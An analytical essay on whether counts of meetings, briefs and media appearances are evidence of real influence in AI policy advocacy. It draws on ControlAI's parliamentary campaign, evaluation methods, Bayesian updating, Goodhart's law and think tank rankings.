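# Do Output Counts Measure Influence in AI Policy Advocacy?

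## What counts as an output and what counts as influence

AI policy advocacy is the work of organizations outside government that try to shape how states and companies develop, buy and regulate artificial intelligence. Think tanks, research institutes and campaign groups write policy briefs, answer government consultations and meet officials. Many depend on foundations and private donors, and they account for the money in annual reports. Those reports rely on things the staff can count, which evaluators call outputs. These counts don't show whether the work changed anyone's decisions, which is much harder to determine.

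ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), which covers December 2024 to January 2026, lists briefings with more than 200 parliamentarians, a coalition of over 110 UK lawmakers, two debates in the House of Lords, 18 media publications and more than 160,000 messages from constituents to US and UK lawmakers. ControlAI did this with fewer than 15 people. Andrea concludes that the group has "proven that directly engaging democratic institutions on the extinction risk from superintelligence works".

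A funder can learn from the list that the group is busy and has access to lawmakers. By its own count, about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign, and supporting it publicly carries some risk for a lawmaker. But nothing in the list establishes that ControlAI has changed a law or a budget. The closest claim is about the two debates. Andrea writes that the group's work "led to" them, and ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* uses the word "sparked". Both are causal claims, and to check them a funder would have to know whether members of the Lords who already worried about AI would have asked for a debate anyway.

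### The results chain

Evaluators sort the items in such a list along a results chain, which runs from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to impact. *The challenges and approaches of measuring research impact and influence* (Siar, 2023) describes this chain as the most common form of a theory of change, an organization's account of the steps by which its work should lead to a result.

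ControlAI's work on one amendment to a British cybersecurity bill can illustrate every step. Most of the figures below come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026). They call for some caution because lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI, and because ControlAI staff supplied some of the data and could comment on the draft.

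| Step | Meaning | The amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money and people | About three UK policy staff, with no parliamentary contacts at the start |
| Activities | What the staff do | Cold outreach to lawmakers, briefings, help with drafting |
| Outputs | What they finish and can count | More than 160 meetings by May 2026; suggestions for the text |
| Outcomes | What other people come to believe, decide or do | 125 parliamentarians sign a statement; MPs table the amendment. Hoped for: Parliament enacts it and data centres prepare for shutdown orders |
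| Impact | What changes in the world as a result | Hoped for: an AI emergency does less damage |

A cross-party group of MPs led by Alex Sobel proposed the amendment, new clause 12, in March 2026. The clause, printed in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would allow regulations that empower a minister to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It would also require the government to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI.

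ControlAI controls the first three rows of the table. For example, it can decide to hold more meetings. From the fourth row on, somebody else has to act, and any step may fail to lead to the next. On Think Tanks' *Think tanks and impact* (2025) includes a story that Damien King, who runs a Jamaican think tank, told at a 2025 conference. A minister enthusiastically endorsed one of the think tank's reports, which would have looked like a success in an annual report, but implemented none of its recommendations over seven years.

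Organizations can also influence policy with hardly any countable outputs. Todd Moss, of the think tank Energy for Growth Hub, recalls in *What is Think Tank impact?* how a few organizations worked for many years to get the World Bank to drop its ban on financing nuclear power. They published no reports and held no public events. A funder who ranked the campaigns it supported by number of publications would have put this one last.

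Writers also use the word "impact" differently. Moss uses it for the rule change itself, which is an outcome in the table. Siar reviews a scheme from AcademyHealth, a US health research organization, that arranges effects in a pyramid with awareness at the base and impact at the top. Its suggested measures of impact include briefings for policymakers, which are outputs in the table. Two grantees may therefore both report "impact" when one means a new law and the other means a series of briefings.

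### Influence as a difference

An organization's influence, in the strict sense, is the difference between the decision officials took and the one they would have taken if the organization had done nothing. Nobody ever observes that second decision, the counterfactual. When the decision is still uncertain, influence is a change in the probability of an outcome. A group that raises a good clause's chance of passing from 20 to 30 percent has had influence, even though the clause will probably fail.

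The British bill illustrates the difficulty of attributing influence. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a response to AI-enabled cyber risks. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical commentary, that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies, require them to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. ControlAI had spent nearly two years telling lawmakers that Britain needed binding rules on powerful AI, but that sequence alone does not show that its campaign led to the amendment.

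But a ministry alarmed by a recent hack might have drafted the government's amendment without hearing from any campaigner. Sobel cited the hack, which an AI system had carried out autonomously, in a PoliticsHome article urging the Lords to take up his clause. US lawmakers were considering similar shutdown powers after the hack. The government's amendment also only partly matches new clause 12, since Smith describes powers to inspect and test, while the clause was about shutting systems down. Estimating ControlAI's influence would mean asking whether the government would have acted anyway, and if so, whether it would have acted later or with a weaker text.

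Evaluators distinguish attribution, which credits a change to one actor, from contribution, which means only that the actor was one cause among several. Siar thinks attribution to a single study is usually inappropriate, because policy tends to rest on a body of research that gradually changes officials' thinking. One estimate in Siar's review puts the average lag from research finding to policy and practice at 17 years. Claiming contribution is usually more honest, but it is easy to abuse, since nearly everyone who attended the meetings contributed something, and a funder still needs to know how much.

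Accounts differ on ControlAI's part in new clause 12. lgonza writes that Sobel drafted it with the group's input. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the group as "happy to work with" Sobel to propose it, and Computer Weekly reported only that the group backed it. All three accounts may be accurate, but they would support giving ControlAI quite different shares of the credit.

Other groups also blur the line between outputs and influence. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, lists 8 major reports and over 40 media features alongside a statement that two US bills on AI chips incorporated its research. The bills are an example of uptake, the appearance of a group's proposal in an official text. Uptake is much stronger evidence of influence than a media count, though the sponsors might have found the same idea elsewhere.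 Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* gives the percentage of an Australian department's AI guidelines for industry that the institute "co-written or influenced". Anyone can check co-authorship from a title page, but a claim of influence needs an argument, and a single percentage doesn't show how much of each it includes.

### Three ways officials use research

A brief that an official has clearly read may influence them in different ways. An essay from the Hewlett Foundation, a large US funder of think tanks, distinguishes instrumental use, where findings shape a specific policy or how officials carry it out, from conceptual use, where findings change how officials think about a problem. A legislator who adds whistleblower protection to a bill after reading a proposal for it has used the research instrumentally. When ControlAI briefs lawmakers who, according to Andrea, had never heard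 of the risks of superintelligence, the effect is closer to conceptual use.

Researchers also recognize symbolic use, where an official cites research to defend a decision already made. This resembles what the sociologist Carol Weiss called the tactical model in 1979, in which, by Siar's summary, policymakers use research to delay action, evade criticism or escape responsibility for unpopular results. Suppose a ministry has settled on a light approach to AI regulation and then quotes a think tank's paper in the press release. The think tank gains a prominent citation, but the paper did not change the decision, so D₁ equals D₀.

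Citation counts can mislead because more visible uses of research may be less influential. Symbolic use requires a citation, since citing the research is its purpose. Conceptual use may leave no written trace, and the person affected may not remember where the idea came from.

The Hewlett essay describes researchers at a South Asian meeting who spoke fluently about the problems they were working on, but fell back on the numbers of papers, events and tweets in a session on measuring impact. The essay recommends showing conceptual influence through positioning, meaning who invites the think tank in, who asks it questions and which partners it chose. On Think Tanks goes further, reporting that all four keynote speakers at its 2025 conference rejected uptake as the highest form of impact and preferred to ask whether think tanks help create conditions for better policy. A group that looks only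 for adopted recommendations will miss most of what research does. But the broader the definition of influence, the harder it is to discover that a grantee had none, and a funder choosing between grantees needs to be able to find that out. For example, an invitation to a ministry is evidence of access, but it doesn't show that the access changed any decisions.

### How political scientists measure influence

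Political scientists have tried to measure influence for decades, mostly by studying lobbyists. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) sorts their methods into three approaches and finds serious faults in each.

Process tracing uses documents and interviews to reconstruct the steps between a group's demand and the final decision, and tests rival explanations. One well-known study traced how the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company heads, helped to bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. Its evidence was the group's access to decision-makers, the reappearance of the group's ideas in their decisions, and the timing. The method's main weakness is missing evidence. If lobbying took place in private, a strict researcher finds a gap in the chain and may wrongly conclude that nothing happened, so the method tends to underestimate influence. It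 is also slow, which limits it to a few cases, often the most contentious ones.

An easier approach is to survey groups about their own influence or that of their peers, or to ask expert observers. This captures every channel at once, including less visible ones, but it measures perceived influence. Groups may also exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or understate it so that opponents do not organize against them. Dür found non-governmental organizations complaining that business dominated European trade policy, while business lobbyists complained about the power of the non-governmental organizations. These biases make it hard to interpret On Think Tanks' survey result that 70 percent of participating think tanks claim direct policy influence.

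The remaining approach, preference attainment, compares what a group wanted with what it got. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz applied it to 15 European Commission proposals. For each one they took the distance between a group's ideal position and the lead ministry's first position, then subtracted the distance between the group's ideal and the final national position:

influence score = |ideal − first position| − |ideal − final position|

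Suppose 100 on a scale is the strictest AI rule anyone proposes. A group wants 80, and the ministry starts at 30 and ends at 50. The ministry has moved 20 points toward the group's position, so the score is 20. Researchers can calculate this score for many decisions at once, and it can capture influence that left no written record. But the ministry may have moved for other reasons. The score would still be 20 if a cyberattack had prompted the change and nobody had read the group's brief.

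The formula can also understate influence. If industry pressure would have moved the ministry down to 10 and the group held it at 30, the formula gives zero, although the group's true influence was 20 points. Dür calls this problem counteractive lobbying. The choice of baseline also matters. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers account for the reversion point, the policy that would apply if no new decision passed.

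Dür recommends combining methods, since process tracing tends to miss influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it. He admits that there is no obvious rule for reconciling their results when they conflict. He also warns against inferring influence from how active a group is, which applies directly to output counts. The European Commission probably anticipates the reaction of farm lobbies before it proposes changes to agricultural subsidies, so those lobbies can shape a proposal while doing very little. Other groups lobby hard mainly to attract or satisfy members.

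### Who decides, and what record remains

All these methods need a decision to examine, and the paperwork differs a great deal depending on where advice on AI lands.

Laws and regulations leave the best record. Legislators vote, ministers decide which bills get time, and regulators write detailed rules under powers the law gives them. In the United States, most federal rulemakings have a docket, a public file that holds the proposal, the comments and the final rule. In Britain, the parliamentary page for new clause 12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), shows that the House had reached no decision on it as of 3 June 2026, and Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) shows how each MP voted on a later change to the same bill. The record can also make advocates look more influential than they are. ControlAI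 drew up a whole bill on superintelligence, which Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, so getting a full bill introduced may show less influence than changing one line of a government bill.

The record of contacts is less complete. US lobbyists must file reports, and Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) used them to compile five years of data on who lobbied on AI. British ministers disclose their meetings, and lgonza found 530 with the AI industry over five quarters and about one with ControlAI. But MPs do not have to disclose theirs. ControlAI's 160 meetings were mostly with parliamentarians outside government, so for most of them a funder has only the group's own records.

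Decisions are more scattered in government purchasing. In a US agency, the office that needs an AI system writes the requirements and a contracting officer signs the contract. Both work within government-wide rules on buying AI, which the White House budget office sets by memorandum. The public can read the memorandum and usually the tender and the award notice, but earlier drafts generally stay inside the agency, along with any sign of who suggested a particular requirement.

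Influence on company policy leaves the least evidence. Executives decide, sometimes with a board's approval, and they largely choose what to publish. Outsiders can compare successive versions of a published safety policy. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their safety framework, but they do not have to say who suggested the change. Outsiders may also lack facts about what companies do. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, listed access to models, evidence of safety before release and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in UK regulation. Often the best evidence that outside advice reached a company is the adviser's own email and whatever an employee is willing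 to confirm.

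## Theory: when a count could carry information about influence

Advice leaves so few traces in the public record that a funder may have little evidence except the counts a grantee reports. Those counts can be evidence of influence, but a long list of meetings makes it likelier that a group is influential only if groups without influence tend to have shorter lists. Similarly, coughing is weak evidence of tuberculosis because so many people without tuberculosis cough.

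Evaluators can express this as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same observation would be in each case:

likelihood ratio = P(count, if the group had influence) ÷ P(count, if it had none)

Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, calls the top number the sensitivity and the bottom number the Type I error. To update an estimate, a funder multiplies the odds it would have given before seeing the count by this ratio:

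odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the ratio is 1, the estimate stays where it was, however impressive the count looks.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder wants to know whether a grantee changed at least one government decision last year, and the only evidence is the number of meetings the grantee held with officials. From experience, the funder thinks about 20 percent of such groups changed a decision, which is odds of 0.25. The numbers here are invented.

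| Meetings in the year | Share of influential groups | Share of groups without influence | Likelihood ratio | Funder's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 60% | 48% | 1.25 | 24% |
| 1 to 19 | 38% | 32% | 1.19 | 23% |
| None | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 2% |

Learning that a group held twenty meetings raises the funder's estimate of the probability that it had influence from 20 percent to 24 percent, which would hardly justify a different grant. Learning that it held none lowers the estimate to 2 percent. The effects differ because meetings in this example are close to necessary for influence but far from sufficient, since any group with a few staff in the capital can get them.

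Befani illustrates the same pattern with a group that may have influenced an institution's strategy. If it did, the group's report and the strategy will almost certainly agree in broad terms (probability 0.95), but they may well agree even if it didn't (0.50). Finding agreement raises a 50 percent estimate of the probability of influence to 66 percent, while finding none lowers it to about 9 percent. Evaluators call this a hoop test, because a claim must pass it to remain plausible but gains little support by passing. With long stretches of identical text, finding them changes the estimate more than not finding them. Befani puts their probability at 0.50 with influence and 0.05 without, so finding them raises the estimate from 50 to 91 percent, while not finding them lowers it only to about 34 percent. The probabilities are Befani's illustrative judgments, not measured frequencies.

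The zero in the table is informative only if the funder counts something that influence requires. Publications are a poor choice because a group can also influence officials by advising them in private. If 15 percent of influential groups and 20 percent of other groups publish nothing, a zero lowers the estimated probability that a group is influential only from 20 to 16 percent.

Several weak counts could in principle add up to strong evidence. Befani calculates that six independent observations, each with a probability of 0.6 if a claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, would raise confidence from 50 to 92 percent. But a grantee's counts are not independent, because its meetings, briefs and media appearances all tend to grow with its budget. A funder who treats them as separate evidence is mostly counting the budget three times.

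The hardest number to estimate is the share of uninfluential groups that have a high count, because no grantee's annual report contains it. Befani warns that evaluators tend to set this number too low for a theory they favor, partly because they forget rival explanations. A funder who admires a grantee is likely to underestimate how many groups held just as many meetings but had no influence.

### Meetings with allies

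There are good reasons to think the gap between influential and uninfluential groups is small. One is that advocates mostly talk to people who already agree with them. Political scientists long found this puzzling, since a lobbyist trying to change votes should spend time on the undecided. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, offer an explanation based on the US Congress. Legislators care about many issues and have too little staff time for all of them. A lobbyist who specializes in one issue can give a sympathetic legislator analysis, political intelligence and labor, which helps the legislator get more done on that issue without anyone changing their mind.

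They compare the help to a matching grant, which benefits recipients only if they put in some of their own resources. In their example, a lobbyist brings a legislator a good idea for an amendment. The legislator tells an assistant to drop other work and develop it with the lobbyist, so the office does more on this issue and less on something else. The model predicts that groups will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those able to get things done, and will seldom approach opponents or the uncommitted. It also explains why legislators make time for think tanks that have no votes or campaign money to offer.

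Evidence mostly supports the prediction that groups lobby their allies. Alemán and Dockendorff used records of lobbying meetings that Chilean law requires and found that both business and labor groups clearly preferred to meet with allies. This finding doesn't show that the groups' help made those allies more effective.

If Hall and Deardorff are right, a count of meetings is hard to interpret in either direction. A group can hold a hundred meetings without persuading anyone and still have influence by helping legislators who already agree with it. Hall and Deardorff point out that a study relating legislators' votes to lobbying contacts will therefore underestimate the effect of lobbying. A funder needs to know what the legislator did that they would not otherwise have done. If a group writes material for a speech the legislator had already decided to give, the legislator saves some time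 and may spend most of it on other issues. If the group supplies an amendment that nobody in the office could have drafted, the effect may be large, but the annual report would count one meeting in either case.

The number of meetings may even rise as a proposal becomes less likely to pass. Hall and Deardorff suggest that legislators will then turn to more promising issues, and a single-issue group might compensate by lobbying its allies harder. Spending is also hard to interpret. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections*, start from the problem that researchers do not know what they can infer from lobbying expenditure about a group's strategy or its agreement with policymakers.

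### When officials do the inviting

Officials' own choices can also raise the count. Hall and Deardorff expect legislators to start many of the contacts with lobbyists, and cite research showing that congressional offices often call like-minded lobbyists for help. An AI minister who favors light regulation will probably invite think tanks that favor it too. Those think tanks will report more roundtables than their critics, even if the minister's policy would have been the same without those meetings.

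Sometimes, however, officials invite a group to meet because its earlier advice was good and they relied on it. The number of meetings is then evidence of influence, because influential groups are invited to more of them. But the meetings don't cause the influence, so a funder who noticed the correlation and paid another grantee to hold more meetings wouldn't make that grantee more influential.

### Shared causes and rare successes

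Many organizations usually push for the same policy change at once, and events that none of them control also affect the outcome. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, compare two American campaigns. Advocates of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades on research, media work, coalitions and grassroots organizing, and Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Advocates of a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions made a similarly large effort for more than a decade, with support from large businesses and an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Both campaigns would have had very high output counts. Teles and Schmitt think the difference in outcome may have been mainly luck.

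Two campaigns prove little, but larger studies give only mixed support for a link between effort and success. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) describes work by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who followed 98 issues over four years and found no consistent relationship between lobbying resources and political success. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a different conclusion about influence, but they studied the policy positions of leading interest groups, not how much each group spent or did. Some interests may influence policy while extra activity by any one group makes little difference.

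Successes are also rare. Teles and Schmitt argue that even well-designed and well-funded campaigns usually miss their goals, and that a few notable wins have to make up for the failures. If only 2 percent of grants change an important decision, a count with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 raises the probability that a given grant did so to 2.5 percent. Even a ratio of 10 would raise it only to about 17 percent. Totals also give a meeting that changed a clause the same weight as one that changed nothing.

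Teles has compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which a polluter is the target. The chamber is empty day after day, and when it isn't depends mostly on chance, but advocates must have the bullet ready. So years of briefs without any visible result may be wasted effort or essential preparation, and a funder can't tell which from the number of briefs.

### What happens when funders reward the count

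Output counts become less reliable once grants depend on them, because they are no longer just by-products of the work. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Some of this happens even if nobody cheats. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a measure M as the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

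M = G + ξ

Here M would be a group's output count, G its influence, and ξ everything else that affects the count, such as its budget or its taste for publishing short papers. If a funder picks the groups with the highest M, it picks partly for influence and partly for a large ξ. How much harm this does depends on how often extreme values of ξ occur. When ξ follows a normal distribution, extreme values are rare, and the link between count and influence fades only slowly as the funder becomes choosier. When ξ follows an exponential distribution and G is bounded, the link disappears among the groups with the highest counts, so being choosier brings no further gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. In the strong version, extreme values of ξ are even more common, and more common than extreme values of G, so among the top scorers, groups with higher counts tend to be less influential.

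They also give a rough limit on how selective a funder can safely be in the bad cases. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, the funder should not select a smaller fraction of applicants than √(1/ρ² − 1). For a correlation of 0.9, that is about half. Safely picking the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Even a correlation of 0.9 between outputs and influence would be surprisingly high, and many funders support far fewer than half of their applicants.

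It is unclear which case applies to advocacy. A few large or prolific organizations produce many times more than the rest, which suggests extreme discrepancies. But influence is probably just as uneven, which makes the strong version less likely.

The main results also assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which looks doubtful here. A grantee that spends Friday writing an extra brief for its annual report may have given up a day of helping an official redraft a clause, so its count rises as its influence falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm can be unlimited in a worst case where the discrepancy depends on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis beyond independence and suggests a basic check of whether the measure and the goal stay correlated among the cases that score highest on the measure.

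Counts can also be gamed deliberately. Lithuania tied research funding to measurable outputs. Leiden Madtrics' *Insular policy feedback*, based partly on 57 interviews, describes how a small scientific elite acted as researchers, evaluators and policymakers at the same time between 2005 and 2022, and shaped the criteria to its own advantage. Cycles of gaming and countermeasures followed. A funder that asks its largest grantees to design the reporting template runs a similar risk.

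### Cheap outputs

An output could be informative if it is hard to produce. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling, a signal works when weaker candidates find it too difficult to imitate. A careful 40-page analysis of an AI bill used to take weeks of expert time, so producing one showed at least that a group had expertise and cared about the bill. Language models have removed much of that work.

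The clearest evidence of what happens next comes from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models became widely used, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. In a simulation with no written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

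In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined the launch of a one-click cover-letter tool on the same platform. After the launch, the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52 percent. Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues note that this could favor established workers over newcomers.

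Funders and officials know more about the organizations they judge than an employer skimming fifty bids knows about the bidders, so the effect on policy briefs is probably in the same direction but may be smaller. When anyone can produce a polished brief in an afternoon, publishing twenty no longer shows much effort. The same is true of submitting AI-written consultation responses. If readers rely on reputation instead, new groups will find it harder to get attention, including good ones. Teles and Schmitt describe an older example, in which flooding Congress with phone calls worked because it showed mass support, then became almost useless when everyone did it.

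Meetings have kept more of their value as a signal because an official has to give up time for them. But easily generated text may also reduce a group's influence. In Hall and Deardorff's model, a group helps by saving a legislator's office work, and a summary is less useful to an office that can generate its own.

### Judgment or method

Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should mostly stop evaluating individual acts of advocacy. They see evaluation as trained judgment and compare a good evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst, who works from official statistics, insiders and known lies. The evaluator should know the politics of the issue and have the trust of the people involved. They want funders to support a range of organizations and strategies, judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, and check whether a policy survives after it passes.

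Teles and Schmitt's most radical suggestion is to evaluate the advocates instead of the advocacy. A funder would ask whether an organization can read a changing political situation, attract good people and adapt when its tactics fail. It would also find out whom others in the field listen to and trust. Teles and Schmitt admit that these opinions can be biased, since competitors for the same money may judge each other too harshly and friends too kindly. They praise conservative foundations whose staff read their grantees' work instead of demanding metrics, and write that events have vindicated this approach many times. They don't compare those foundations with others that relied on metrics, so the claim rests on their experience.

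Evaluators objected in replies published by the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluation can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but argued that it can help advocates find out which of their assumptions were wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer, of the Center for Evaluation Innovation, pointed to a decade of new tools. Lisa Ranghelli described a study that followed sets of advocacy groups in 13 states over five years and checked their claims with policymakers, peers and the media. In their answer, Teles and Schmitt cited a "logic model" with 43 possible components from which the evaluator could choose at will. They argued that choosing among the components is already a judgment and that evaluators should admit this.

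That criticism is fair. Befani's probabilities are judgments too, but other people can dispute them, for example by showing that identical wording is common even where no influence took place. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes contribution tracing, a method that applies this reasoning and sets explicit criteria to reduce confirmation bias. Befani and a colleague used it to evaluate a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. A program officer who writes "60 percent of influential groups and 48 percent of the others" is guessing, but those figures show how weak the evidence is, which "they had a very active year" would hide. A similar dispute over scoring rubrics has since arisen in AI grantmaking.

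Firetail, a consultancy that has built its approach to evaluation on Teles and Schmitt's argument, later interviewed them about their article for *A shield not a sword*. Teles said the article was meant to help people "push back against nonsense", including vanity metrics such as downloads and retweets, but denied being "a complete measurement nihilist". Teles thought organizations should measure things to improve their own work, but that the same measurement may become an audit once a donor looks at it. Schmitt thought the evaluation field had absorbed some of the article's lessons. By then the two sides were fairly close. The main remaining dispute is whether a funder can see a grantee's numbers without distorting them, and Goodhart's law suggests that Teles is right to worry.

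### When counts should track influence

Halpin and Fraussen (2017) argue that judging influence takes detailed knowledge of the issue, while engagement in policy is easier to measure across many groups. Counts are a reasonable measure of engagement. They can track influence as well only if the people a group engages with can usually act on its advice and few others offer the same advice. These conditions are more plausible for an obscure technical standard that three organizations follow than for a national AI bill.

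A funder should compare groups of similar size working on similar issues, or compare one group with its own past, because forty meetings by a group with four staff are different evidence from forty by a group with sixty. The count should come from a record the grantee doesn't control, such as the meeting registers Chile requires, and the grant shouldn't depend on the count.

Above all, the output should be hard for an uninfluential group to obtain. Suppose officials asked 40 percent of influential groups for help with a draft last year, but only 8 percent of the others. These numbers are also invented, but they give a likelihood ratio of 5, so one such request would raise the funder's estimated probability that the group is influential from 20 to 56 percent, far more than twenty ordinary meetings would. The ratio would be lower if officials mainly ask groups that already share their views,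 so the funder should also find out what the official planned to do before making the request.

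## Surveys and rankings: what think tanks and AI funders measure now

An official's request for help with a draft bill is better evidence of a group's influence than a count of meetings, but think tanks mostly track whatever is easiest to count. For *Whose Bright Idea Was That?*, Bressan and Hoxtell (2023) asked think tanks around the world how they measure their own effectiveness. Both worked at the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, and the German development ministry paid for the study.

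### What think tanks track

Bressan and Hoxtell interviewed 19 people from 16 think tanks in 2022. The think tanks, none of which specializes in AI, were spread across every inhabited continent and included the Brookings Institution in Washington, the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, and Triangle in Lebanon. Because the researchers picked the sample for variety, it can't show how common any practice is. But it includes some of the world's best-known think tanks, which should find measurement easier than an AI policy group with ten staff.

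Interviewees most often mentioned website and social media figures, such as unique visitors, downloads and followers. Most of their organizations also counted publications and media appearances. The interviewees had little confidence in these numbers as measures of their impact. None claimed to have a system they found useful in all cases, and most questioned at least some of the metrics their own organization collected.

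One interviewee described a two-year project whose recommendations seemed, from the download figures, to have had very few readers. After the 2020 US election, the interviewee said, the incoming Biden administration adopted the recommendations as part of its platform. This is one person's account, and the administration may have had other sources for the same ideas. But a funder who had looked only at downloads would have judged the project a failure.

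Staff keep collecting numbers they distrust partly because funders ask for them. Interviewees complained that reporting requirements push them toward inputs and outputs, which are easy to measure. Better methods also cost more, and everyone interviewed struggled to find the resources to measure impact. Staff often had to do it on top of their project work. Only one of the think tanks had paid for an outside evaluation, and only once. Bressan and Hoxtell heard of no donor that had commissioned one.

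Some organizations do more than count their output. Staff at a think tank that works to end violent conflicts log each publication and meeting and rate its effect on the people it was meant to reach, recording whether they learned something new or changed their attitude or behavior. These are outcomes, so the log is more useful than a count of meetings. But staff rate their own work, they don't always know how to record confidential meetings, and it takes effort to update a rating after a project ends.

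Bressan and Hoxtell think the clearest evidence of influence is qualitative, such as an official telling a think tank that its research shaped a decision. Funders should still check such statements, because officials have reasons to be polite to people they will meet again. A Jamaican minister, for example, endorsed a report and then implemented none of it.

Think tanks apply the word "impact" loosely. One list of the indicators they use includes the number of job applicants, clean financial audits and "likes" on social media, along with a few that bear directly on influence, such as the appearance of a think tank's language in legislation. The number of institutions that ask for expert advice is also on the list and is probably one of the more informative figures.

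### Ranking think tanks by attention

Outsiders have also tried to compare think tanks. Clark and Roodman (2013), in *Measuring Think Tank Performance*, built an index from public data that took only a few weeks to collect. It gives equal weight to five indicators: social media fans, website traffic, the number of sites that link to the think tank's site, mentions in the news, and scholarly citations.

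To combine such different figures, they compared each one with the average for the group:

score = 5 × (think tank's figure ÷ group average)

An average think tank therefore scores 5 on each indicator, and the overall score is the mean of the five. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had 765,655 social media fans, compared with an average of 105,011 among the 18 US think tanks. That gave it 36.5 for social media and helped it earn the highest overall score, 17.4. Brookings came second with 11.9. Without the social media indicator, Brookings would have led Heritage by 14.4 to 12.6. Clark and Roodman suspected that many people follow ideological think tanks partly to show their own beliefs.

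Large organizations have an obvious advantage in such a ranking, so Clark and Roodman also divided every figure by the think tank's annual spending. Many positions changed:

| Think tank | Annual spending | Rank by total | Rank per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage Foundation | $80.4 million | 1 | 5 |
| Brookings Institution | $88.9 million | 2 | 11 (tied) |
| Cato Institute | $23.6 million | 3 | 1 |
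| RAND Corporation | $266.9 million | 6 | 18 |
| Center for Global Development | $9.8 million | 12 | 4 |
| Center for a New American Security | $5.2 million | 17 | 3 |

The Center for a New American Security had 240 scholarly citations to Brookings's 1,960, but it scored about twice as high on citations per dollar because its budget was a seventeenth the size. RAND, which does a lot of contract research for the US government, fell to last place. Advice that goes straight to the agency paying for it may never attract a follower or a newspaper mention.

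Whether to adjust for budget depends on what the reader wants to know. A funder comparing grantees needs some adjustment, and Roodman and Clark (2013), in *Cato Tops New CGD Index of Think Tank Profile*, argue that a donor with $100,000 cares more about the following a think tank builds per dollar than about its total following. But the index gives only the average return on a think tank's total spending, and the next $100,000 could achieve much more or much less.

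Clark and Roodman called the result "public profile" because they did not think they could measure influence with such data. They considered counting outputs but decided that the quantity of a think tank's work is a poor indicator of its impact. Counting private meetings and contacts with policymakers, where they thought influence was often concentrated, would have been laborious or impossible. Citations seemed closer to influence, since policymakers have to notice an idea before they can adopt it, but Clark and Roodman pointed out that some think tanks succeed by staying out of sight. They also acknowledged their own interest, since they worked at the Center for Global Development, which relies on public outreach and did much better after the adjustment for budget.

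The label became looser over time. When the Center for Global Development updated the index in 2015, it said a strong public profile was likely to be a good marker of influence. That is plausible, but the index has no data on policy decisions to test it. In that update, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace ranked 6th per dollar, up from 13th two years earlier, mainly because its social media following had grown about sixfold and its scholarly citations had doubled. The Center noted that one viral post can greatly increase a following even when it reflects badly on the think tank.

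Eight of the 264 works that Brookings published in 2012 received about two-thirds of the scholarly citations to that year's output. If influence is similarly concentrated, an average per publication or per dollar is a poor guide to what a typical piece of work achieves.

### Ranking think tanks by reputation

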